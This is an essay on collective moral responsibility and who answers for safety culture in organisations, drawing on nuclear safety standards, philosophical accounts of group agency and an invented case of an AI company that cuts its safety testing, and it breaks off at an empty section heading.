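# Collective moral responsibility in organisations, and who answers for safety culture

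## What responsibility and safety culture mean, with a case used throughout

Collective moral responsibility is responsibility that people ascribe to a group as a whole, such as a company or a government department, and not only to its individual members. Most writing on the subject is backward-looking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), the usual question is whether a group can cause harm and deserve blame for it as a group, though a growing literature addresses what a group must do to repair a harm or prevent it from happening again. Philosophers have settled neither question, but after an accident in an organisation, somebody still has to decide whom to blame and who should work to prevent another.

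### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in different ways to a modern state's decisions, so it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. The usual responses were to blame whoever stood at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the whole body. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to judge individuals.

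The problem also arises outside government. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) used the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the financial crisis that began in 2007 as examples. He added that when many people are involved, those who bear some of the responsibility are less likely to recognise it, and others are less likely to hold them responsible.

*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines the problem more strictly. According to the definition quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, the problem arises only when it is reasonable to hold the collective responsible but unreasonable to hold any individual in it responsible. This is a much stronger claim than Thompson's, which also covers cases where the responsible people are merely hard to find and a better investigation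 may identify them. The stricter situation is close to what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where harm calls for blame but no individual meets the conditions for it, or for enough of it. Thompson's version is the better starting point because it leaves open whether such gaps exist.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Some of the trouble comes from the word "responsibility", which has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in 1968 with a short story about a drunken sea captain, using the word in a different sense in almost every sentence. Deborah Johnson reprints the story in full in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on Hart's scheme and uses four senses, which the captain's story illustrates.

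| Sense | Meaning | In the captain's story |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Having the duties that come with a post | As captain, he was responsible for the safety of passengers and crew |
| Causal | Being a cause of what happened | He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship |
| Legal liability | Being open to punishment or a claim for compensation | A criminal court and a civil court both found against him |
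| Moral | Being a fit target of praise or blame | He is morally responsible for the deaths |

Hart also included capacity, which means being of sound enough mind to answer for one's actions. There were rumours that the captain was insane, but the doctors disagreed. Porter and colleagues leave capacity out because they assume the people they discuss have it.

Someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A driver who has a heart attack and runs a stop sign is causally responsible for the crash but may deserve no blame, as Johnson notes. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Hart noticed that the tense of the verb can indicate which sense is meant, as Karin Boxer explains in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. When the person is alive, "she was responsible for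 it" is a statement about causes, while "she is responsible for it" is a statement about legal or moral liability.

A person can have a role responsibility without holding an important office. In Hart's example, two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. But Hart doubted that every duty attached to a post counts as a responsibility. A soldier whose officer orders him to pick up litter has a duty, but hardly a "responsibility". Hart's best guess was that the word fits duties that need care and attention over a long time. Looking after safety in an organisation is plainly such a duty.

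Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. People often use the word interchangeably with "responsibility", but a person can be responsible for a harm and never have to account for it to anyone. Thompson wants accountability to match responsibility because sanctions on the wrong people create the wrong incentives.

Questions about responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* gives the example of an armed siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister. The backward-looking question is what responsibility the marksmen and their commanders bear for the death, and the forward-looking one is what duty they had, before anyone fired, to protect bystanders, relatives and fellow officers. Everyday speech blurs the two, since "moral responsibility" often just means a duty, as in the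 claim that the United States has a moral responsibility to assist Ukraine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* excludes that use and reserves the term for the relation between people and their own conduct that makes praise or blame appropriate.

*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, following van de Poel and Zwart, distinguishes two forms of the problem of many hands. The backward-looking form occurs when something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible. The other is forward-looking and arises when a result requires collective action. In this second form, each of the people needed can reasonably suppose that the job belongs to someone else, and there may be no one to blame yet.

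### When an individual is morally responsible

Thompson's test for individuals has two conditions. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the usual conditions as control and knowledge, both of which Aristotle already had. The difference is mostly in how the conditions are grouped. Thompson's second condition covers both control and knowledge, and Thompson also needs the causal condition because the question is about outcomes as well as acts.

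Under the ordinary test of causation, a person caused an outcome if it would not have happened but for what they did. In organisations this test excuses too many people. Staff are often interchangeable, so each can say, perhaps truthfully, that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that whoever accepts this excuse from one person has to accept it from the next, until nobody is left to hold responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act.

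Porter and colleagues suggest a similar test from legal theory, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Suppose three people push a car off a cliff when any two could have managed it. No single push was necessary, but each person belongs to a pair that was sufficient and would have failed without them, so all three are causes. The test is deliberately easy to meet, and it doesn't determine who contributed most or who deserves blame.

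Whether an individual can be named also depends on how one describes the outcome. There may be no individual who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but there may well be one who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well, as Thompson argues.

Ignorance only sometimes excuses people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's mistake seems to excuse him, until we learn that he ignored a sign above the button explaining what it did. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance like this is at most a partial excuse. They disagree about how much a person must have foreseen. Some require a belief that this particular kind of harm might follow, while others require only a belief that someone might get hurt.

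Thompson sides with the less demanding view, at least for people who run organisations. It is enough that an executive should have known that mistakes such as skipped procedures were probable, even if the executive did not foresee that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure. Thompson's example is a job with strong incentives to finish fast.

Michael Zimmerman developed a more radical position, that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act or omission that the person knew to be wrong. John would be to blame for his ignorance only if he had skipped the sign knowing that he ought to read it. Since people seldom neglect things knowingly, the argument could excuse many of them, including most managers who never thought about a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that people could then escape blame just by not thinking about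 what they do. That reply seems strong for organisations, where thinking about certain risks is part of someone's job.

Officials are compelled less often than they suggest. "I had no choice" usually means that the speaker did not choose the options. Aristotle's sea captain must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, but he still chooses between them. Thompson concludes that narrow options do not cancel responsibility. They do change what we can fairly blame a person for, so a fair judgement has to state which alternatives were realistic at the time.

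### Crowds, teams and organisations

Groups differ in how far they can act as groups. The philosopher Peter French distinguished aggregates from conglomerates, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains. An aggregate is a loose collection of people, such as the crowd that gathers round a car accident. A conglomerate is an organisation that has procedures for making decisions and admitting members, and it stays the same organisation while the people in it change. Clubs and sports teams fall somewhere between the two. Their members share an aim and act together, but what the group intends may be no more than what its members jointly intend.

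The difference affects who can be blamed. Any blame for what a crowd does falls on its individual members, but French thought an organisation could itself be blamed. That would make it what philosophers call a group agent, a body whose procedures let it form aims and judgements and act on them as a unit.

In Virginia Held's example of an unorganised group, three passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building with a bleeding leg. They cannot agree on what to do first, so they do nothing. Held argued that the three were responsible as a group for failing to organise themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the situation called for one sensible person to take charge, so any blame belongs to each of them separately. The objection is persuasive for three strangers, but less obviously so for colleagues who had years to organise themselves.

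Authority within an organisation is the recognised power to decide, to direct others or to stop an activity. It usually goes with seniority, or rank, but a person can have one without the other. A crane operator who is allowed to refuse a lift in high wind has authority over that lift, while the firm's finance director, who ranks far higher, may have none.

### Safety culture

Safety culture is the shared attitudes, habits and arrangements that determine how much attention an organisation gives to safety. Safety standards make this culture everyone's concern, from senior managers down, without naming one person who answers for it.

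An organisation's culture can play a large part in an accident even when it is hard to hold any one person responsible for that culture. In 2018 an Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent and was the only person held criminally liable. Porter and colleagues mention several possible failings higher up, including a failure to instil a good safety culture. It is much harder for a court to establish when a company failed to instil such a culture, or which managers were at fault, than what a driver was doing in the minutes before a crash.

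### The running case

An invented case about a company that builds AI models lets readers compare the competing views on the same facts. Porter and colleagues consider the problem of many hands especially severe in AI, because so many people and institutions influence how a system behaves.

The company cuts a safety test of a new model from four weeks to one. A release committee then votes on whether to release the model. Its four members hold seven votes between them, and release requires four votes. All four members vote in favour, the company releases the model, and the model causes harm.

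| Who | Votes | Part in the events |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 3 | Voted for release |
| Head of research | 2 | Voted for release |
| Head of product | 1 | Voted for release |
| Head of safety | 1 | Voted for release |
| Engineer | None | Saw an anomaly and told only a line manager |
| Board | None | Had tied bonuses to the release date |

The case leaves open what the line manager did with the engineer's warning and whether three more weeks of testing would have exposed the fault. Investigators often face gaps like these, and some of the judgements below depend on how one fills them.

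On the ordinary causal test, no member of the committee caused the release. If the chief executive had voted against it, the other three would still have had the four votes needed. If any other member had voted against it, more than four votes would have remained in favour. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, describe the general pattern. If a person is responsible only when he or she could have prevented the outcome, group decisions often leave nobody responsible.

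The NESS test gives the opposite answer, that every member is a cause of the release. The chief executive and any one colleague make a majority, with five votes if the colleague is the head of research and four otherwise, and neither has a majority alone. So every member belongs to a majority that needed their vote. This seems the better verdict, since otherwise a unanimous committee could act without any of its members having caused what it did.

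An example from Harry Frankfurt supports the same conclusion. Jones decides to do something. Unknown to Jones, Black is ready to make him do it if he wavers, but Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible because he acted for his own reasons. Critics reply that the example may not remove Jones's alternatives (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Either way, the committee members' case is simpler than Jones's, because each of them could have voted no, even if none could have stopped the release alone.

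Knowledge and control are harder to place. The engineer knew about the anomaly but had no vote, and told only the line manager. Whether that silence towards everyone else was a cause of the harm depends on whether a committee member would have acted on the warning. The committee had the power to stop the release but may never have heard of the anomaly. Even so, a member who knew that the test had lasted one week instead of four can hardly claim to have known nothing about the risk. The board did not vote on the release, but its bonus created the kind of pressure to finish fast that Thompson gives as a reason to expect lapses in safety, although even a large bonus is not compulsion.

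Thompson found the same split among people who might have corrected a badly designed organisation. Some knew about the defects but lacked the power to fix them. Others could have fixed them but were unaware of them, though they usually should have known.

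## Who safety standards hold responsible for safety culture, and why they name no single person

A safety standard can settle some questions of responsibility before anything goes wrong, by giving someone the duty to find and correct defects. The term "safety culture" comes largely from the nuclear industry, whose standards assign many duties quite precisely. They make identifiable parties responsible for a plant's safety and for running its management system, but make everyone who works there responsible for its safety culture.

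### From the Chernobyl review to a definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its summary of the IAEA's 1986 review meeting on the Chernobyl accident. In 1988 it described safety culture as the personal dedication and accountability of everyone whose work has a bearing on a plant's safety. Other writers took up the term, but they had no agreed meaning for it and little guidance on how to assess it. INSAG tried to supply both in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually known as INSAG-4.

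The press had used the phrase earlier. The sociologist Susan Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, traces it to the disaster at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. A spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries, implying that the Indian partners were at fault. Eight months later, a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and inspectors found hundreds of longstanding violations there. The national explanation did not last, but it shows how easily people can blame a whole population when they talk about culture.

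INSAG defined safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. That depends on people knowing which issues are significant. Silbey recounts that by 2002, leaks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the head of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner liner. The industry had known about such leaks since 1990, but no engineer had considered that the deposits could do so much damage. Even an attentive workforce can misjudge which issues are significant, which is one reason it matters who is responsible for that judgement.

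### Managers build the framework and staff respond to it

INSAG divided safety culture into two components. One is the framework within the organisation, for which the management hierarchy is responsible. This framework includes the safety policy, the definition of duties, the money and staff for safety work, and the system of rewards. INSAG wanted organisations to have enough experienced staff to do safety work without undue haste, and incentives that did not depend on output alone.

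The other component is the attitude with which staff at all levels respond to that framework. Staff should question what they are doing, follow procedures without taking shortcuts, and pass information on. Before any safety-related task, they should ask themselves, among other things, what they and others are responsible for.

This division gives managers more responsibility than staff. Managers must set up the framework and also ensure that staff respond to it, so a poor response from staff may be a sign of poor management. Staff have no matching duty to ensure that managers build a good framework. INSAG-4, which the IAEA's advisers wrote especially for senior management, says that safety culture "flows down" from what senior managers do.

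Under INSAG-4, most of the invented AI company's failings would count as failures of the framework. Cutting the test from four weeks to one looks like undue haste, and the board's bonus rewarded the release date. The engineer's failure was one of response, but only a partial one, because the engineer did tell a line manager. One of INSAG's self-assessment questions for organisations is whether junior staff have a well-known way to report safety concerns directly to the plant manager. If the company had no such route to its chief executive, the engineer's silence was partly a failure of the framework too.

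### From advice to requirements

The IAEA's *Leadership and Management for Safety* (2016), or GSR Part 2, sets formal requirements on the same subject for facilities and activities that give rise to radiation risks. Requirement 12 begins, "Individuals in the organization, from senior managers downwards, shall foster a strong safety culture." It then requires a management system and leadership for safety that foster and sustain that culture.

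The second sentence matters because of paragraph 4.1. Senior managers may assign others to coordinate developing and maintaining the management system, but senior management "shall retain accountability" for it. Since the system has to sustain the culture, senior management answers for one of the culture's main supports. This does not imply that senior management answers for the culture as such, since a company could have a well-designed reporting system and still have staff who never use it.

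The IAEA's draft guide to these requirements, *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025), goes further, stating that managers at all levels should be personally accountable for fostering a strong safety culture in the areas under their control. Read literally, this comes close to naming one person, because a chief executive controls the whole organisation. The guide does not state that conclusion, and it also says that every member of staff should be accountable for safety. A guide is also weaker than a requirement. The IAEA writes its requirements with "shall" and its guides with "should", and neither binds a member state that has not adopted them.

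The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took a similar approach. Its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result from "a collective commitment by leaders and individuals" to put safety ahead of competing goals. It lists nine traits of a good safety culture, including that leaders show commitment to safety in their decisions and that all individuals take personal responsibility for safety.

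The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had earlier been more specific about who should act. After an incident at the Peach Bottom plant, it stated in 1989 that plant management had "a duty and obligation" to foster a safety culture (quoted in Silbey). The collective wording of the 2011 definition came out of a February 2010 workshop whose panel included reactor operators, medical and industrial users of nuclear materials, industry bodies and members of the public. The NRC intended the 2011 statement to work alongside its earlier ones, so management still had this duty, but a reader who sees only the definition would not know that. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* web page, last reviewed in December 2025, keeps the 2011 definition.

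In aviation, Annex 19, the international standard on safety management, similarly requires both states and service providers to promote a positive safety culture, according to guidance from Uniting Aviation. This requirement places the duty on organisations without naming a person inside them.

### The duties that do have a holder

It would be wrong to conclude that these standards leave responsibility vague throughout. Several matters close to culture have identifiable holders.

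| Matter | Who holds it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of a nuclear plant | The operating organisation formally, and the plant manager by delegation | IAEA (1991) |
| Management system and safety policy | Senior management | IAEA (2016) |
| Safety when contractors do the work | The organisation that hires them | IAEA (2016) |
| Safety of regulated activities | The individuals and organisations performing them | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
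| Safety culture | Individuals in the organisation, from senior managers down | IAEA (2016) |

Only the plant manager is a single person, since "senior management" is usually several people. *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026) explains that in the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the term covers the chief executive, the chief operating officer and other top posts. The problem of many hands can therefore recur on a smaller scale among executives, each of whom may assume that safety is a colleague's concern.

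INSAG saw this danger in ordinary duties, and wanted organisations to review their definitions of responsibility to ensure "no omissions or overlaps and no problems of shared responsibilities". But every individual shares the responsibility for fostering the safety culture.

INSAG came close to naming someone in the IAEA document's questions for operating organisations. These include whether a senior manager has nuclear safety as a prime responsibility, and how that manager's standing compares with that of the heads of other functions. But this manager is responsible for nuclear safety, not for the culture. The question about standing is worth asking about the invented company, where the head of safety has one vote and the head of research has two.

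### Do the reasons for naming no one hold up?

Neither INSAG-4 nor the NRC's statement argues against naming one person as responsible for safety culture. INSAG and the NRC gave reasons for involving everyone, and the NRC explained why it had not written a binding rule. Two other reasons for naming no single person are inferences from specialists' writing on how cultures develop.

Safety standards involve everyone because a culture consists of many people's conduct. INSAG noted that many individuals carry safety responsibilities, and that the highest level of safety is possible only when everyone is dedicated to it. This seems right, and it justifies giving every member of staff a duty. It is also compatible with giving one person a further duty to look after the whole culture. Similarly, a finance director answers for a company's accounts even though they depend on everyone who files an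 expense claim.

A better argument for naming no single person is that nobody controls a culture alone. The standards do not make this argument, but it fits the psychologist James Reason's account in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998). He wrote that safety cultures develop slowly, and that the leaders' character, staff morale, local circumstances and the organisation's history all influence them. A chief executive has some power over the leadership and perhaps over morale, but none over the past. If responsibility requires control, it looks unfair to make one person answer for the culture.

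Some sociologists would go further and say that nobody can engineer a culture so that it reliably prevents accidents. They think culture emerges from people's everyday dealings with one another, and Silbey contrasts them with writers who treat it as a set of attitudes or an organisational design that managers can adjust. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) describes a similar split, between "functionalist" and "interpretive" views, as an important product of the debates up to the mid-2000s.

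The argument from control would also rule out holding a plant manager responsible for safety, since no manager controls every weld, contractor or night shift. Yet INSAG placed delegated responsibility for the plant's safety with that manager. Incomplete control does limit backward-looking blame. Someone who took over a plant last month cannot fairly be blamed for habits that formed over twenty years, but can have a forward-looking duty to find out what those habits are and start changing them. Even if culture is as hard to engineer as Silbey thinks, someone can have the duty to watch for signs of trouble and correct the staffing, incentives and reporting arrangements that make it worse.

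The other inferred reason is that naming one person may excuse the rest. The IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture*, a 2002 INSAG report, gives this some support. It describes three stages that organisations typically pass through. In the first, safety means complying with outside rules, and staff tend to believe that management is responsible for it. In the second, the organisation has its own safety goals, but safety professionals administer them and workers have little involvement. Most employees take an active part only in the third. Naming an officer for culture might keep a company in one of the first two stages, because everyone else might leave the subject to that officer.

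This risk is real, but there is little evidence for it here. INSAG called its three stages simple and idealised, and did not claim that naming someone produces the attitudes of the first stage. The opposite risk is at least as plausible, since a duty that everybody shares can lead to the forward-looking form of the problem of many hands. To judge which risk is greater, research on leaders' influence and on named officers is a better guide than reasoning alone.

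Careful drafting can also reduce the first risk. Paragraph 4.1 of GSR Part 2 addresses almost the same worry by keeping senior managers accountable after they appoint a coordinator. A similar clause could name one person as responsible for safety culture and state that everyone else's duties remain in force. Staff might still not behave as the clause intends.

The remaining reason is that attitudes are hard to enforce. INSAG wrote in 2002 that safety culture "cannot be directly regulated" and that indicators of it are hard to measure reliably. In 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to "monitor or trend values" and left that to the organisations. When commenters asked how it would enforce the policy, the NRC replied that policy statements express expectations and are not enforceable.

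That reply is about the kind of document the NRC had chosen to issue. The NRC kept open the option of writing a rule, but said it thought a policy statement was a more effective way to engage the people concerned. So the statement's non-binding status is no evidence that a binding rule is impossible. The difficulty of enforcing attitudes is also not a reason to name everyone rather than one person, because an inspector who cannot establish what one manager believes about safety is unlikely to find it easier to establish what two thousand employees believe.

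Much of what sustains a culture is visible. INSAG-4 rests on the idea that intangible attitudes have tangible signs, such as whether managers review safety performance and act on the results. According to *Safety culture or safety behavior?*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins thinks that changing how people think is nearly impossible, but that companies can set up structures to monitor whether people follow procedures. An inspector can check whether a named manager set up such a structure and paid for it. The NRC took a step in this direction after Davis-Besse by revising its reactor oversight to help inspectors better detect possible weaknesses in safety culture. Some other fields do have rules that name a person responsible for culture.

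The NRC also gave a second reason for leaving implementation out of the statement, which was that the organisations it regulates range from individual medical practitioners to nuclear power plants. That diversity would also be a reason not to prescribe one job title for all of them. But a rule could let each organisation choose who answers for safety culture and record the choice, and a doctor working alone would name themselves.

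None of these reasons rules out naming one person as responsible for safety culture. The worry that this would excuse everyone else is the most likely to matter in practice, and it depends on how people actually behave.

### Does talk of culture hide who has power?

Silbey argues that talk of safety culture tends to move responsibility down the hierarchy. More than 2,250 articles used the term between 2000 and 2007, up from about 570 in the decade before. Much of the research behind the term, Silbey says, measures culture by surveying the attitudes and behaviour of individuals. The remedies then also target individuals, often the workers with the least authority. This focus leaves out decisions about money, staffing and production. Responsibility then "resides in a cultural ether, everywhere or nowhere", and if that explanation fails, people can still blame operator error.

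The best illustration is the 2005 accident at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had judged safety largely by personal injury rates, which were improving. It cited tired workers as one of the root causes of the accident, but an independent panel found that they were tired because management relied on routine overtime to meet production needs instead of hiring more people.

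Some of Silbey's other evidence is less convincing. After a rail crash at Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people in 1988, the judge who led the inquiry called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime. Silbey presents this as a focus on labourers when the fault lay with management, but labourers do not set recruitment policy or overtime, so the recommendations were in effect addressed to managers. Silbey also links the popularity of safety culture to a political shift from regulation and shared insurance towards individual responsibility for risk. Silbey claims only that the two tend to go together, which is suggestive at most.

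Silbey's more important criticism is that advocates of safety culture, who recognise hierarchy and want leaders to use their authority to bring about change, miss how the same hierarchy stops bad news from travelling upwards. Junior staff often have the critical information and cannot persuade their superiors to believe it. The engineer in the invented case fits this description well. Under Requirement 12, the engineer and the chief executive have the same duty to foster a strong safety culture, although the chief executive has three votes on the release and the engineer has none.

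The standards put more weight on managers than this criticism suggests. INSAG made managers responsible for the framework and answerable for how their staff respond to it. Under GSR Part 2, senior managers remain accountable for the management system even when they delegate. The Texas City panel, which used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times in about 150 pages, placed responsibility for safety with the corporate board. Talk of safety culture can therefore move responsibility upwards, and Silbey accepts that it need not focus on low-level workers.

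Regulators also take some account of power. The NRC issued a policy in 1996 on employees' freedom to raise safety concerns, after managers at the Millstone plant retaliated against whistleblowers, and freedom from retaliation is now part of one of the NRC's nine safety culture traits. INSAG wanted employers to praise staff who stop work because of a reasonable doubt about safety. In its 2025 draft, the IAEA also asks managers to respond urgently to any concern that points to a serious safety issue.

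This reply fits the standards as written better than it fits the way companies and investigators use the idea of safety culture. BP needed an outside panel to redirect its attention from individual behaviour to management. A finding about culture can also leave out who was responsible. The National Academies report that independent investigations of both Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon disaster found the safety culture deficient. Such a finding describes the state of a company, and an investigator still has to establish who could have changed it. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016) share Silbey's view that the term is too narrow, and warn that researchers who study only the part of culture that concerns safety may lose much of what makes the concept useful.

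The standards are also less useful where people's interests differ. INSAG described safety as a common goal, and the NRC acknowledged that safety can conflict with production, schedules and costs. These conflicts between goals are often also conflicts between people, since some gain from an early release while others bear the risk. In the invented company, a collective commitment to safety would not have settled which of the four committee members had to insist on the missing three weeks of testing when a bonus depended on going ahead.

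## The view that the organisation itself is responsible

When a company causes harm, people often blame the company, and on one view they are right to. The philosopher Christian List (2019) calls this view collectivism and defends it in *Group Responsibility*. Individualists hold that only human beings can be morally responsible. Collectivists accept that directors and staff are often to blame as well, but they think an organisation can be at fault in its own right.

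List, although a collectivist, rejects as a non sequitur the argument for collectivism that when individual blame falls short of the harm, the organisation must bear the rest. An unforeseeable flow of pedestrians in a town centre could lead to a stampede that hurts people, even though neither the pedestrians nor the police did anything wrong. Nobody would be to blame. To blame a company, one has to show that it differs from a crowd of pedestrians in a way that matters morally.

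### French on how companies decide

Peter French argued in the late 1970s and 1980s that every company has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is an organisation chart that sets out who may decide what. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own if it followed the right procedure and fits company policy. On his account, when people act within this structure, their acts together make up an act of the company, done for the company's reasons.

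An organisation's reasons can differ from its members' reasons. Suppose the chief executive of the invented AI company voted for release to please investors, and the head of product did so for the bonus. If company policy was to release any model that passed its test, on French's account the company released the model because it had passed.

French also argued from language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pointed to things that can be true only of groups, such as having disbanded or lost a football game. This argument is weaker, because a crowd can disperse, which no single person can do, yet French did not think crowds could be blamed.

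The argument from decision structures also has a gap, because companies often don't follow their organisation charts and rules when they make decisions. A chief executive may settle a question over lunch and let the committee ratify it a week later. If only the official structure produces the company's intentions, it is hard to attribute a widespread habit of ignoring procedures to the company, yet a bad safety culture often consists of such habits.

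### When a group is fit to be blamed

Christian List and Philip Pettit start with a general account of agents. List says an agent needs some representation of how things are, some goals, and the capacity to act on those goals based on its representations. Even a thermostat meets these conditions, since it registers the temperature, has a target and turns the heating on or off. A company meets them too, since it has market forecasts, a strategy and staff who act on both.

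The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's attitudes was metaphorical. In his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most industrial workers are. List replies that economists explain what firms do by attributing goals and beliefs to the firms themselves. If a science needs a property to explain things, we have some reason to think the property is real. An individualist will answer that economists could manage without it, given enough time and information about every manager. List claims only that the argument holds until someone gives a good reason against it, which seems fair.

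Being an agent is not enough for blame. Dogs have goals and beliefs, but we don't hold them morally responsible. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit set three further conditions for moral responsibility. The philosopher Stephanie Collins quotes and then criticises these conditions in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*.

| Condition | What the agent needs | How a company could meet it |
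|---|---|---|
| Normative significance | A choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong | It decides whether to sell a risky product |
| Judgmental capacity | The understanding and evidence to judge the options morally | It has risk assessments and a committee that considers them |
| Relevant control | The control needed to choose between the options | It has a procedure that can stop a sale |

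Companies often meet the first condition. The second is easier to meet than it sounds, because any member who can ask whether a sale would be wrong can put that question to a committee, which can vote on it. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) adds that a group agent has a spokesperson or some other agreed voice, which lets it make and honour commitments. A company that promises its customers four weeks of testing can break that promise, even if no employee made it personally.

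Control is the difficult condition to meet because people do everything that a company does, and they control their own actions, so it is unclear what is left for the company to control. List and Pettit answer that both can be in control in different ways. In their example, water boils in a closed flask and one molecule cracks the glass, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can arrange its staffing and rewards so that somebody will almost certainly approve a hasty release, and whoever signs the form is also responsible for signing it.

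The illustration of boiling water shows that causes at different levels need not compete, but water doesn't make choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia criticises List and Pettit for never explaining what a group's control consists in. It describes a more promising proposal by Kendy Hess, that an organisation acts freely when it acts through its own mechanisms for responding to reasons. This can be checked, because a company responds to reasons if a bad test result regularly leads it to postpone a release, whoever holds the relevant posts. If a company has such a mechanism and bypasses it, there is a good case for blaming the company.

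### Three managers vote on a delay

List and Pettit's best-known argument against Quinton is about voting. Three managers have to decide whether to delay a product's release. They agree that the company should delay if and only if the hazard is serious and the safeguard is inadequate. They vote as follows.

| | The hazard is serious | The safeguard is inadequate | Delay the release |
|---|---|---|---|
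| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent. The second rejects the delay because they think the safeguard will cope with the hazard, and the third because they think there is little to guard against. But their majority decisions are not consistent, because the managers accept each of the grounds for delay by two votes to one and reject the delay by the same margin. Three managers can vote on the two premises in 64 ways, and six of those produce this conflict.

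The company needs a consistent position to act on, but both ways of reaching one commit it to a judgement that most of its managers reject. If it counts only the votes on the delay, it releases the product. To defend that decision consistently, it has to deny either that the hazard is serious or that the safeguard is inadequate, and two of the three managers accept each of those claims. If it instead adopts the majority view on both claims and draws the conclusion from them, it delays the release, which two of the three managers oppose.

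List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. Suppose a group must judge several logically connected questions using a procedure that works for any consistent views its members might hold, treats the members equally, and always gives complete and consistent answers. No such procedure can settle every question by applying the same rule to the members' votes on that question alone. So nobody can work out the group's judgement on a question without also knowing the members' votes on other questions and how the group combines them.

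With three premises, a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. In List's example, a court must find a defendant liable if he did a certain act, a contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each of the three judges rejects a different premise and accepts the other two, so each thinks the defendant is not liable. But a majority accepts each premise, so if the court reasons from those majorities, it finds him liable. In the same way, a company could release a product that all its managers thought it should hold back.

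The court example shows that a group's view can differ from what most of its members think, but it does not prove that the group deserves blame. Once the procedure is fixed, the members' votes still determine the outcome, and an individualist can blame the members for adopting or keeping a bad procedure. List agrees that a group's actions depend entirely on what its members do, but he claims that finding the defendant liable is the court's act and not any judge's, much as walking is something a person does and a leg muscle does not. The comparison is imperfect because judges, unlike muscles, can foresee the results of their votes.

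### Collins on culture and character

French, List and Pettit mostly discuss decisions, but a safety culture builds up over years, often without anyone deciding to have it. In *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), Collins argues that an organisation can also be blameworthy for its attitudes and character traits.

Collins uses "organisation" to mean a large group of people who occupy roles in a structure, with divided labour, lines of command and a procedure for making decisions. "Large" means that the members do not all know one another personally. The structure describes how the members should relate to one another, whoever fills the roles. On this account, an organisation is a material thing, and its members are parts of it as an engine and wheels are parts of a motorcycle.

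Collins's main example is the Australian royal commission into banking, which reported in 2019. It found that the country's biggest banks had charged customers, some of them dead, for services the banks never provided, and had forged customers' signatures. The commission attacked a culture of "dishonesty and greed" and held the banks themselves culpable. It did not state whether the banks' fault amounted to more than the faults of the people involved. Collins thinks an organisation's fault can amount to more, because its greed or negligence need not correspond to any member's.

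This version of the view fits safety culture best, because a company can treat testing as an obstacle year after year even if each manager makes only small, defensible cuts. But it is hard to tell an organisation's attitudes from attitudes that happen to be common among its staff. Collins counts only what members do and feel in their roles. An accountant's carelessness in checking the firm's invoices may therefore be the firm's carelessness too, but carelessness on a ski slope has nothing to do with the firm. Many real cases will be less clear.

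### Objections and replies

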